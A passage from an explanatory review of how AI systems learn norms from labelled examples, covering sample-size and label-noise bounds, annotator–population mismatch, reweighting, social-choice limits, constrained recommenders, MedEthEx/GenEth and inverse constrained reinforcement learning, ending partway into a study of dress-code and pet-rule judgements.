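# Learning Norms from Labelled Examples: Size and Quality of the Example Set, and Whom the Annotators Represent

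## How a norm is learned from examples, and the three ways it goes wrong

A norm, or normative constraint, is a rule that permits or forbids an act or an output, regardless of the benefits. "Do not publish a private person's home address" is a norm. Programmers can write a few norms into an AI system by hand, but most of the norms people live by have no complete written form, and a written version gives the wrong answer in cases its drafters didn't foresee. The alternative is to show the system cases that people have judged. A learning program looks for a rule that reproduces those judgements, then applies it to new cases.

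The example set is the collection of cases, each with a human label such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". An annotator is a person who labels cases, or chooses between outputs, to train or test a system. The target population is the people who will use the system or be judged by it, and whose norm it ought to follow. In a household that trains its own robot, the annotators are also the target population. In commercial systems, the two groups are mostly different people. The companies behind chat assistants, for instance, paid contractors to do the labelling, and the public uses the result.

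A norm rules out some options and does not rank the rest. It does not let a gain in one place make up for a loss in another, as a goal such as maximising sales or deliveries per hour does. A delivery robot that has learned not to cross private gardens goes round a garden even when the short cut would save ten minutes, but it can still choose among all the other routes. Watching people at work gives plenty of evidence about what they want but very little about what they would never do, since people who follow a norm rarely break it in front of an observer. An example set for a norm therefore needs forbidden and borderline cases, which someone has to find or invent.

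Norms also differ between groups and can change over time. Drivers keep left in some countries and right in others, so a driver who moves abroad may have to learn the norm again. A developer who wants a system to follow "the norm" therefore needs to specify whose norm and as of when.

### Labels, preferences and rewards

The usual method is supervised learning. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes it as a program using pairs of an instance (here a case) and a label (here a verdict) to build a useful approximation of whatever produced the labels. Developers normally hold some of the labelled cases out of training and test the finished system on them. Held-out accuracy is the share of these cases on which the system agrees with the labels, which usually come from the same annotators who labelled the training set.

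Developers often collect comparisons instead of verdicts on the free text that language models produce. Preference data record which of two or more outputs an annotator judged better. A reward model is trained on these data to score outputs as the annotators would. In the common version, a formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring output. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

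This process turns what annotators may have held as a constraint into one weight in a quantity to maximise. An annotator who sees two answers that both reveal a private address still has to pick one, and the record shows only that it was the better of the two. In the reward model, the breach becomes a deduction. If an answer loses three points for revealing the address and gains four for helpfulness, it ranks above a bland answer that scores zero.

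### Three sources of error

A program that screens posts for a neighbourhood notice board can learn its rule from old posts labelled by a team of moderators. It then applies that rule to the residents' new posts. A wrong verdict can have three causes.

Sampling error comes from having too few examples. Several rules fit all the examples the program has seen, and it picks a wrong one that more examples would have ruled out. Label noise consists of labels that differ from what the same annotators would choose on careful reflection, for instance because they misread a sentence, clicked the wrong option or were tired. Mismatch error comes from annotators and the target population holding different norms. For example, the moderators may remove every post that accuses somebody of theft, and stand by those decisions on reflection, while the residents want to read such posts.

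More labels from the same moderators reduce sampling error and, if there are enough of them, average out noise, but they don't reduce the mismatch between the moderators' norm and the residents'. Held-out accuracy doesn't detect this mismatch, because the test labels also come from the moderators. A program can therefore score 99% on the held-out posts and still learn a rule the residents reject.

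### How many examples are enough when every label is right

Sampling error is the easiest part to treat mathematically. Suppose we describe each post by ten yes/no features, such as whether it names a private person, quotes a price or shows a child. A candidate rule requires, excludes or ignores each feature, and permits the posts that meet all its conditions. There are therefore 3^10, or 59,049, candidate rules. Suppose also that the moderators' norm is one of these rules and that they never mislabel a post.

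The program can then discard every rule that contradicts an example and keep any rule that remains. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give a proof of a few lines that this works. A rule that is wrong on more than a share e of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − e, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − e) to the power m. There are fewer than H such bad rules, where H is the number of candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is below H times that figure. The developer wants this chance to be at most d. Solving for m, with a little rounding in the safe direction, gives

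m ≥ (1/e) × (ln H + ln(1/d))

where e is the error allowed (and has nothing to do with the base of the natural logarithm, ln) and d is the chance of failure. With d at 5%, 280 examples suffice for an error of 5%, and about 1,400 for an error of 1%. The first figure is easy to check. A rule that is wrong on 5% of posts agrees with 280 random posts about six times in ten million, and 59,049 chances of that size add up to some 3.4%. Learning theorists call a rule that passes this test probably approximately correct, a criterion that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984.

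*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies the same formula to moral learning, where it might be used to estimate how many labelled acts of courage a machine needs before it can recognise courage in new ones. Because the formula uses only the logarithm of H, adding candidate rules requires relatively few extra examples. Going from ten features to forty raises the number of rules to about 12 quintillion, but the number of examples rises only from 280 to about 940. Removing all restrictions on the rules requires far more examples. Ten yes/no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of post, and a program that considers every possible way of sorting these into permitted and forbidden needs about 14,300 examples by the same formula, many times the number of kinds. Such a program has no grounds for carrying a verdict over from one kind of post to another.

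The No Free Lunch theorems generalize this, and Stenseke illustrates them with a weather forecaster. Three days of sun or rain have eight possible histories, and across all eight, equally weighted, any forecasting method is wrong half the time. Learning works when the program's starting assumptions happen to suit the world it is in. Stenseke argues that for norms, those assumptions need a moral justification as well as a statistical one. Whoever chose the ten features for the notice board had already decided what could count for or against a post. If the moderators care about sarcasm and no feature records it, their norm is not among the 59,049 rules, and the guarantee no longer applies.

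The guarantee also requires that the examples resemble the cases the system will handle. Diochnos notes that the theory assumes both follow the same distribution, and that rigorous results usually depend on this assumption. In Angluin and Laird's illustration, a customs official learns to spot smugglers from the travellers at one site, and the resulting rule may be useless at another. Even at the same site, a rule can fail on rare cases. If posts with photographs of children make up 4% of the traffic, a rule that gets every one of them wrong can still be within an allowed error of 5%. A random sample of 280 posts also has about a 6% chance of containing no instance of a type that makes up 1% of the total. A developer who cares about a rare kind of case has to collect examples of it deliberately and set a separate error limit for it.

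### What noisy labels cost

If a learner discards every rule that contradicts an example, a single wrong label can make it discard the right rule. Angluin and Laird instead keep the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. They assume that each label flips with the same probability n, which is below one half, independently of the case and of the other labels.

The method works because noise of this kind does not change which rule looks best. If a rule is truly wrong on a share r of cases, then it disagrees with a share n + r(1 − 2n) of the noisy labels. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong. A rule with a true error of 2% disagrees with 30.8% of them, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The better rule still comes out ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 8 points to 3.2, and a small gap takes a larger sample to detect. Using a standard inequality on how far averages stray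 from their expected values, Angluin and Laird arrived at a bound which Diochnos restates as

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/d) / (e² (1 − 2n)²)

Strictly speaking, n is an upper limit on the noise rate, which the developer must know or estimate. For the notice board, with d at 5% and an allowed error of 5%, noise of 10% requires about 18,300 examples and noise of 30% about 73,400. The higher noise halves the gap between good and bad rules, so it requires four times as many examples, just as halving a survey's margin of error takes four times the sample.

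Most of the jump from 280 to 18,300 examples comes from a cruder argument rather than from the 10% noise, since the formula already gives about 11,700 with n at zero. That argument estimates each candidate's disagreement rate separately, which makes the number of examples grow with 1/e². *Noise in Classification* (2020) contains a sharper result for random noise, in which the number grows with 1/e and with 1/(1 − 2n), neither squared. Under that result, 30% noise multiplies the requirement by about 2.5 instead of 6.25. The result leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it can't give an exact count for the notice board, but it suggests that the older figures are higher than necessary.

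Both bounds are worst-case guarantees. They hold whichever candidate is the true norm and whatever the mix of posts, including mixes that never occur, so an ordinary program on an ordinary mix may need far fewer examples. Stenseke adds that the theory may have limited relevance to current practice, because large neural networks generalise well from their training data and nobody has a rigorous explanation of why. The formulas are less useful for predicting how many examples a developer needs than for showing how that number changes when the developer tightens the error limit or the labels contain more errors.

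Angluin and Laird's formula can help a developer decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose the developer pays three moderators to label each post and takes the majority verdict. (Majority vote is an aggregation rule, a method for turning several annotators' labels into one training signal; averaging is another.) If the moderators' errors are independent, the vote reduces label noise from 30% to 21.6%. By the formula, the program then needs about 36,400 posts, or 109,000 labels, against 73,400 if each post is labelled once. When new posts are plentiful, by this formula, the money is better spent on labelling more of them. But repeated labels also show which cases the annotators disagree on.

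Noise also limits the score a system can achieve. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect rule agrees with only 90% of the held-out labels. Diochnos uses this to estimate the noise rate from the data, since the best rule's rate of disagreement with the labels approaches the noise rate as the sample grows. The estimate is sound only if the true norm is among the candidate rules. If it is not, some of the remaining disagreement comes from the limited set of rules, and a developer may blame the annotators for errors caused by a missing feature.

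Real annotators make more mistakes on hard cases. Diochnos covers this under the name Massart noise, which lets the flip rate vary from case to case as long as it always stays below one half. Deliberate sabotage can be far worse. If anyone may contribute to the example set and an attacker can replace whole examples, both case and label, then no learning program can guarantee an error below e once the attacker controls a share e/(1 + e) of the examples. For a 5% target, that share is about 4.8%. The attacker picks one kind of case that makes up 5% of all cases and supplies as many false examples of it as there are honest ones. The program then cannot tell which label is right, however many examples it collects.

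### The floor that mismatch sets

Now suppose that the moderators are careful and the example set is enormous, but moderators and residents disagree on 12% of posts. A program that copied the moderators' norm perfectly would be wrong for the residents on that 12%. The actual program departs from the moderators' norm on 1% of posts. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a departure on a disputed post gives the residents' verdict, while a departure on any other post adds an error. The program's error rate for the residents is therefore 11% if all its departures fall on disputed posts and 13% if none do.

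If the moderators' wrong labels, 12% of the total, were scattered at random, Angluin and Laird's bound would guarantee 5% error from about 20,300 examples. Random errors mostly cancel because the right label outnumbers the wrong one among similar posts. But on the posts that moderators and residents dispute, every label is wrong from the residents' point of view, so a learning program has no majority of right labels to recover. More examples from the same moderators would not help. Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million moral judgements, took them from a narrow group of people, and another 1.7 million from the same group would not have narrowed any gap between their judgements and other people's.

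The 12% depends on the mix of cases as well as on the two groups of people. *Structured Credal Learning*, a preprint by Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), analyses what happens when the cases and the labellers can both change between training and use. In a simulation, they gave two artificial labellers different cut-off points on a scale and slid a window of cases along it, changing the mix of cases by the same amount with each move. The distance between the two sets of labelled data stayed modest over most of the scale but rose sharply when the window reached the stretch between the cut-offs, the only place where the labellers disagreed. They call this gating, meaning that the mix of cases determines how much of an existing disagreement shows up. Suppose the moderators and residents of the notice board disagree only about posts that accuse somebody of theft, which make up 12%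 of the example set. If a run of burglaries raises these posts to 30% of the traffic, the floor also rises to 30%, although no moderator or resident has changed their mind.

A developer can measure mismatch by asking members of the target population to label some of the same cases. Four hundred posts labelled by both groups would be enough to estimate a 12% disagreement rate to within about three percentage points. Venkatesh and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed mix of cases, where the uncertainty that comes from the labellers equals the largest disagreement rate between any two of them. A developer can estimate that rate from ordinary data, but it covers only the labellers who took part. If forty moderators agree with one another, the estimate will be small however much the residents disagree with them.

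### Many labels from few people

So far, the residents have all held the same norm. Populations are usually divided, and the developer wants to know what share of people would forbid a given kind of act. Measuring that share requires counting people, as a survey does, but an example set usually counts labels.

Labels from one person resemble each other. A strict annotator is strict on Monday and on Tuesday, about language and about photographs. Survey statisticians express the resemblance as a within-person correlation, which is 0 if two labels from one annotator are no more alike than labels from two strangers, and 1 if each annotator only ever gives one answer. If N labels come from annotators who supply k labels each, with a within-person correlation of r, then they are worth

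N / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent labels. This figure is the effective sample size. Forty annotators with 1,000 labels each supply 40,000 labels, and with a correlation of only 0.05 these amount to about 785 independent ones. Further labels from the same forty people cannot lift the figure above 40/0.05, or 800. Spreading the work over more people changes the picture entirely.

| Annotators | Labels from each | Total labels | Worth in independent labels |
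|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | about 785 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | about 798 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | about 6,700 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | about 27,600 |

If the developer only wants to learn what these forty people think, all 40,000 labels count in full, and the formulas for sampling error and noise apply unchanged. The labels count for less only when the developer treats the forty as a sample of a wider population. A developer who overlooks this will report that half the population forbids an act, with a margin of error of half a percentage point, when the margin is really about three and a half points.

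Even that figure assumes that the forty annotators were drawn at random from the target population. If they all answered the same job advertisement, 785 measures how precisely the data describe people who would answer that advertisement, rather than the target population.

### Reweighting a lopsided pool

If the developer knows how the annotators differ from the target population, they can correct part of the mismatch by reweighting, which means counting the labels of under-represented groups more heavily.

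Suppose group A makes up 80% of the annotators, and 30% of its members would forbid residents to post a photograph of a suspected thief. Group B makes up the other 20%, and 80% of its members would forbid it. In the whole pool, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40% would forbid the act, so a majority vote permits it. But the residents are half A and half B, and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% of them would forbid it. The verdicts differ because the two groups are mixed in different proportions, even though no annotator mislabelled the example or was unreasonable.

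To restore the balance, each label from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each label from B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share that forbids the act is then 55%, as it should be. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends more on a few heavily weighted people. The standard measure of effective sample size under weighting is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 labels, each from a different annotator, with 80 in A and 20 in B, that is 10,000/156.25, or 64. A sample of 64 has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too wide to tell 55% from 45%. The developer would need roughly 600 labels in the same proportions to reduce the margin to five points. If only 5 of the 100 labels come from group B, the effective sample size falls to 19. If none do, reweighting is impossible.

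The method also assumes that the annotators from group B are typical of group B, which may be false of people who take up annotation work. It can correct only for characteristics that the developer recorded. If the disagreement about photographs is between parents and non-parents, but the developer recorded only age, weighting by age may leave most of the gap in place.

### Sampling people and cases together

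An example set is a sample of cases and, through its annotators, a sample of people. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats both kinds of sampling in one framework. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and its classical models assume that everyone's view on every issue is available. Qiu instead uses a sample of views, each collected by drawing an issue at random, with important issues more likely to be drawn, then drawing a random member of the population and recording that person's view on the issue. A decision procedure uses this sample to choose from a limited set of candidate policies. Juries and legislatures fit this description, and Qiu presents the training of language models on preference data as another instance, in which the candidate policies are the ways the model could be made to behave.

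For issues with two possible answers, Qiu shows that the sample reflects the whole population to within e, for every candidate policy at once and with a chance of failure of at most d, as long as the number of pairs is at least

(c/e²) × V × (ln V + ln(1/e) + ln(1/d))

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is: the largest number of issues on which the candidates between them can produce every possible combination of answers. It does the work that ln H did for the notice board. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so the same number of pairs serves a town or a continent. Under these conditions, choosing the policy that agrees with the most sampled pairs, which is Qiu's version of majority vote, comes within 2e of the best average agreement that any candidate could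 reach.

The result is possible because every pair involves a new random draw from the population. Forty annotators who make a thousand comparisons each therefore do not supply 40,000 such pairs. If the forty came from one labour market, the theorem applies to that labour market.

The procedure maximises the share of people who agree with the policy, averaged over issues. If the population splits 55 to 45 on every issue, the best possible policy agrees with 55% of the sampled views, and the same 45% of people may lose each time. The procedure treats their labels as Angluin and Laird's method treats accidental mislabels, by following the majority and counting the rest as disagreement to minimise. This is the right way to handle careless labels, but it also outvotes a minority's considered view. Whether that is acceptable depends on the norm and cannot be settled by statistics.

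Another difficulty arises when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as "answer", "answer with a warning" and "refuse". Qiu proves that when the candidate policies include every possible ranking of the outcomes, no procedure that works from samples can always satisfy three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the procedure should not reverse them. Second, its ranking of two outcomes should depend only on how people rank those two. Third, if the population leans one way, a large enough sample should produce a settled answer. The theorem extends the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can combine individual rankings into a collective one and satisfy a similar set of conditions. A developer who moves from yes/no verdicts to graded responses therefore has to give up one of the conditions, however large the sample.

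## A film recommender taught by a parent, and a rule taught by ethicists

When one person has the authority to set the norm, as a parent does for what a child may watch, the system doesn't need to combine many people's verdicts. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender for this situation. The parent marks some films as suitable or unsuitable when setting up the child's account, and the recommender must respect those marks while it learns what the child enjoys.

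### The parent's marks and the child's ratings

The recommender is a contextual bandit, a program that receives a description of the situation (the context), picks one option, and observes the reward of that option only. It therefore has to use some of its choices to try options it has little data on. Balakrishnan and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the program keeps an estimate of each option's reward and a measure of its uncertainty. At each step it draws a plausible value at random for every option, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates its estimate. The program sometimes draws a high value for an option with a low but uncertain estimate, and so tries that option again.

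Learning happens in two phases. In the first, the program picks options and the teacher replies that each is allowed or not, which gives it a separate estimate of how acceptable each option is. In the second phase the teacher is absent. The program receives ratings but hears nothing more about whether it has broken a rule. It picks the option with the highest value of

w × estimated reward + (1 − w) × estimated acceptability

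where the designer sets the weight w between 0 and 1. At 0 the program follows only the parent, and at 1 only the child.

Because this is a sum, a high enough rating can override the parent's rule. Suppose the child would give a forbidden film (acceptability 0) a reward of 0.9 and a permitted film (acceptability 1) a reward of 0.2. When the weight on the reward, w, is 0.5, the permitted film scores 0.6 and the forbidden one 0.45. When w is 0.75, the forbidden film scores higher, with 0.675 to the permitted film's 0.4. If the estimates were exact, any w below 0.5 would prevent violations, since a forbidden film could score at most w and a permitted one at least 1 − w. The estimates are never exact, so some violations can occur at lower weights too.

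Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings, and filled in the missing ratings by statistical prediction. No parent took part. The researchers assigned each user an age band at random, following US census proportions, and wrote a table of seven age bands by ten genres showing which genres each band could watch. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was forbidden to the user's age band. The program had no access to the table and learned only from verdicts derived from it on 200 films, which were left out of the second phase. The numbers below are violations in 50,000 recommendations, averaged over five runs in which the program chose its teaching examples at random.

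| Teaching examples | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 177 | 258 | 646 | 3,045 | 24,155 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 31 | 202 | 1,987 | 27,503 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 7 | 200 | 2,582 | 27,541 |
| 75,000 | 0.2 | 6 | 266 | 2,434 | 27,499 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 212 | 2,417 | 27,654 |

More examples nearly eliminate violations at the two lowest weights. At a weight of 0.5, examples beyond 10,000 don't help, and about 200 violations remain no matter how well the program has learned the rule. Most of these are forbidden options that the program chose for their high reward, and only a lower weight would remove them.

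Obeying the rule reduced reward only slightly here. Regret is the average gap between the best available reward and the one obtained. With 100,000 examples, it was 0.277 at a weight of 0 and 0.222 at a weight of 0.25. A comparison program that had the table itself and never broke the rule had a regret of 0.229. At a weight of 0.5, regret fell to 0.193, but with the 212 violations.

The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. When the program used Thompson sampling to choose what to ask the teacher, violations at a weight of 0 fell from 787 with 5,000 examples to 224 with 75,000, then rose to 489 with 100,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues had proved a bound on regret for this version, and were surprised that random questions did better. Thompson sampling probably did worse because it soon concentrates on options it predicts the teacher will allow, so it collects few examples of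 forbidden ones.

These figures are weaker evidence about a real household than they seem. The program saw a film and picked one of the 100 users to recommend it to, so it only had to find someone suitable, which is easier than judging which films are acceptable for one particular child. The 5,000 examples come to about 50 per user, which a patient parent might label, but 100,000 come to 1,000 per user. The artificial parent also never made a mistake and objected only to genres, while a real parent may object to a single scene that a list of genres wouldn't record.

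Balakrishnan and colleagues ran a second test on dosing records for warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. They gave patients two invented characteristics at random and forbade the drug to anyone who had both. The program earned reward only by prescribing the correct dose, so obeying the rule always meant giving up reward, whereas the film recommender could usually find another film that was both permitted and popular. At a weight of 0.25, after 50,000 teaching examples, the program still broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions.

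Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe an alternative that avoids the sum. It stores a person's preferences and the ethical priorities as two separate sets of conditional statements, such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red", and computes the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the program follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, it works down the person's ranking until it reaches an option close enough to the ethical priorities. Someone still has to set the thresholds, but a strong preference can no longer override them.

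### When the teacher is not the user

The child uses the recommender, but it is meant to follow the parent's norm. A gap between what the parent forbids and what the child would like is therefore not a mismatch error, since closing it would defeat the recommender's purpose. Unlike in most cases, accuracy on the parent's held-out labels is the right test here, because the parent is both the annotator and the person whose norm counts.

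This arrangement is legitimate because of facts about parents and children that are not in the data. Law and custom give parents this authority, and parents are accountable for how they use it. Young children cannot yet judge for themselves what will frighten or harm them. The parent's rule also applies to only one household, so it does not bind neighbours with other views. But the authority shrinks as the child grows, which is a problem for a system that is instructed only at set-up and never corrected afterwards. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose letting the system ask the teacher questions during the second phase, which would help.

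The paper's other examples are harder to defend. In one, a family stops the recommender from offering horror films to its older members. The program would learn this rule exactly as it learns the parent's, but an adult who can choose their own films hasn't authorized relatives to choose for them. The family would need the person's agreement, or good evidence that the person could no longer decide. In another, a guardian group sets limits for children generally, which overrides parents who would have set different ones. In a third, a doctor rules out an effective drug to protect the patient's quality of life, although the patient may judge that quality differently.

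Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundary. They leave the question open, but want affected users and communities to have a voice.

### Four cases and an explicit rule

Parents have authority because they are responsible for a child, while any authority ethicists have comes from their expertise. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built a medical adviser called MedEthEx on that basis. It deals with one dilemma, which arises when a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

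MedEthEx scores each action by how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. These duties are prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. Ethicists judge that the health care worker should accept, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting and represents the case as −4, −4 and +3. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on this case and three others, out of 18 that the scheme allows.

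| Refusal | Right action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy worth a few more months, by a man convinced he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

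The program used these to produce a principle that also covers the other 14. Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

No weighted sum of the three duties can reproduce even the four verdicts. Let h, b and a be positive weights for preventing harm, doing good and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires h + b to exceed a, and the antibiotic verdict requires 3a to exceed 4(h + b). Together, these would make 3a larger than 4a, which is impossible. Anderson and colleagues therefore wanted a form of rule that could state separate conditions. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical advisory system that does use weights for a similar set of duties, but places them on the links of a causal graph.

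Four examples are enough partly because ethicists picked informative ones. The sample-size formulas assume random examples, so they don't apply when a teacher chooses the cases that separate one rule from another. Four are also enough because people make the hardest judgements before the program starts, such as whether a refusal is fully autonomous. Under Anderson and colleagues' criteria, irrational fears and values likely to change make a refusal less autonomous. If a doctor puts the patient's religious belief in that category, the value for respecting autonomy drops from +2 to +1, the case becomes −4, −4, +2, and the principle now favours trying again. Two doctors who accept the same principle can therefore get opposite advice about the same patient, and more training cases would not prevent this.

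### One step of the induction

Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the method into a general tool, GenEth, which starts with no duties. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features and says which action is right. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale that distinguishes the cases.

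GenEth generalises by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. In assisted driving, for example, the car must either take control or leave the driver alone. In the first example, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver alone. The differences between the two actions on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy are (0, 0, 2). Swapping the actions gives the negative example (0, 0, −2). The program starts with a rule that accepts everything, with a lower limit of −2 on each difference, and raises the limits until the rule excludes the negative example, which here only requires raising the limit for autonomy to −1.

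In the second example, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative is (0, −2, 2). The existing rule gets both wrong. No single set of limits can fix this without rejecting one of the positive examples, so the program adds a second clause. An action is now preferable if its difference on staying in lane is at least 1, or if its differences on staying in lane and autonomy are both at least −1. The new rule accepts both positive examples and rejects both negative ones.

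The driving principle had five clauses after six cases. The program makes each clause as general as the examples allow, so a clause also covers cases nobody has judged, until a new example contradicts it. But a driver who objects to a takeover can read the clause that caused it and trace that clause to the case it came from, which isn't possible with the recommender's estimates.

To test GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question most of the ethicists gave the program's answer. But 60% of the questions were training cases, so the figure doesn't measure held-out accuracy. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched the program's. Without that person, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. Agreement was lowest on the dilemma MedEthEx was built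 for, in which a patient refuses treatment.

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This restricts the training cases to those with a consensus, which keeps label noise low. It does not address the mismatch between the ethicists and the people affected by the rule, since no patients or drivers took the test.

### Prohibitions inferred from what people avoid

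Parents and ethicists label both acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but often the only data available are recordings of people doing a job properly, with no violations among them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the unstated rules behind such behaviour, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) cover its methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the older, better-known inverse reinforcement learning infers what people are trying to achieve, whereas the constrained version usually assumes that this is known and infers what they won't do to achieve it.

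Suppose the delivery robot that must keep out of private gardens learns from human couriers. Its program is given that couriers want to finish early and that cutting across a garden saves ten minutes, but no courier ever does it. If the couriers are competent, the program can infer that something forbids the shortcut.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identify the limits of this reasoning. An avoided action reveals a prohibition only if it would have earned more than what the expert did. Otherwise, the expert had no reason to take it even if it was allowed. Many different sets of prohibitions and penalties fit the same behaviour, so Yue and colleagues aim to recover the whole set of constraints that explain it with as few prohibitions as possible, a set that no number of demonstrations can narrow to one.

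They also bound the error in the inferred penalties. Part of the error comes from the program's inaccurate model of how the environment responds to actions. The rest comes from misjudging how much each avoided action would have gained, multiplied by a factor that can be as large as the maximum penalty divided by the smallest gain that experts gave up. If the smallest gain is one minute instead of ten, the factor's upper limit is ten times higher. Prohibitions are therefore hardest to learn this way when people give up little by obeying them.

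A single labelled example would settle whether couriers may cross a certain garden, but inferring this from their journeys alone can take hundreds of examples. If half of all couriers would cross the garden when allowed to, the chance of ten all avoiding it is about one in a thousand. If only one in a hundred would cross it, some 300 journeys without a crossing are needed before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

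*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) tested a version for soft constraints, which are rules that people break when the reason is good enough, such as a speed limit in an emergency. The program gives each feature of the environment a penalty. It raises the penalty if a planner using the current penalties would meet the feature more often than the demonstrators do, and lowers it if the planner would meet the feature less often. On grids of 81 squares, with up to 100 demonstrations, the program almost never inferred a constraint that wasn't there, even when demonstrations were few. Penalties learned from 50 demonstrations on one grid also helped it learn a rearranged grid faster.

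Glazier and colleagues did not count the constraints that the program missed. They explain that if no sensible route passes near a forbidden square, the demonstrations contain no information about it, so a count of misses would be misleading. That is reasonable for comparing methods on a grid, but a robot in use may have to go where no courier has demonstrated a route, and there it could break a constraint it never learned.

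Choosing demonstrations carefully can reduce the number needed. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks the demonstrations likely to reveal most about the unknown constraint, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. The program can also explore for itself, though it may break rules it hasn't yet learned. Yue and colleagues give two strategies for this kind of exploration, with proven limits on how much data each needs.

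In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to learn a constraint without exploration or recorded violations. Their program uses only safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. It then uses this model to find routes close to the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward, and treats them as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. It combines these examples with the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum, under which a constraint at any moment either has no influence on the expert's choice or is exactly at its limit. The researchers report that in simulated robot tasks their method produced safer behaviour with less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings. Their theory covers how errors in the movement model affect the recovered constraint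 when the constraint's general form is known, but it gives no guarantee far from the demonstrations.

When someone doesn't take an available option, all these methods infer that it is prohibited. But a courier who takes a longer route out of habit, or who has never noticed the footpath, supplies the same evidence as one who is obeying a rule. Even if there is a rule, the recording doesn't show whose it is. If the courier company bans its staff from a public footpath for insurance reasons, a robot trained on their journeys will avoid the path too, even though nobody in the town objects to people using it.

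## Dress codes and pet rules: when the question put to annotators matters more than the amount of data

In MedEthEx, people scored the facts of a case and a program turned the scores into a verdict. A developer who has to enforce a rule on thousands of items might divide the work the same way, asking annotators whether a photograph shows a short skirt and having a program apply the dress code. If the code forbids short skirts and nothing else, this ought to give the same verdict as asking annotators whether the outfit breaks the code.

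Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people who saw the rule reported fewer violations than a program derived from the factual answers of people who hadn't seen it. Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher than people who judged violations directly.

### Four rules and two questions

The researchers wrote four short codes based on real ones. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features.

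| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in a block of flats | large; badly groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum comments | negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

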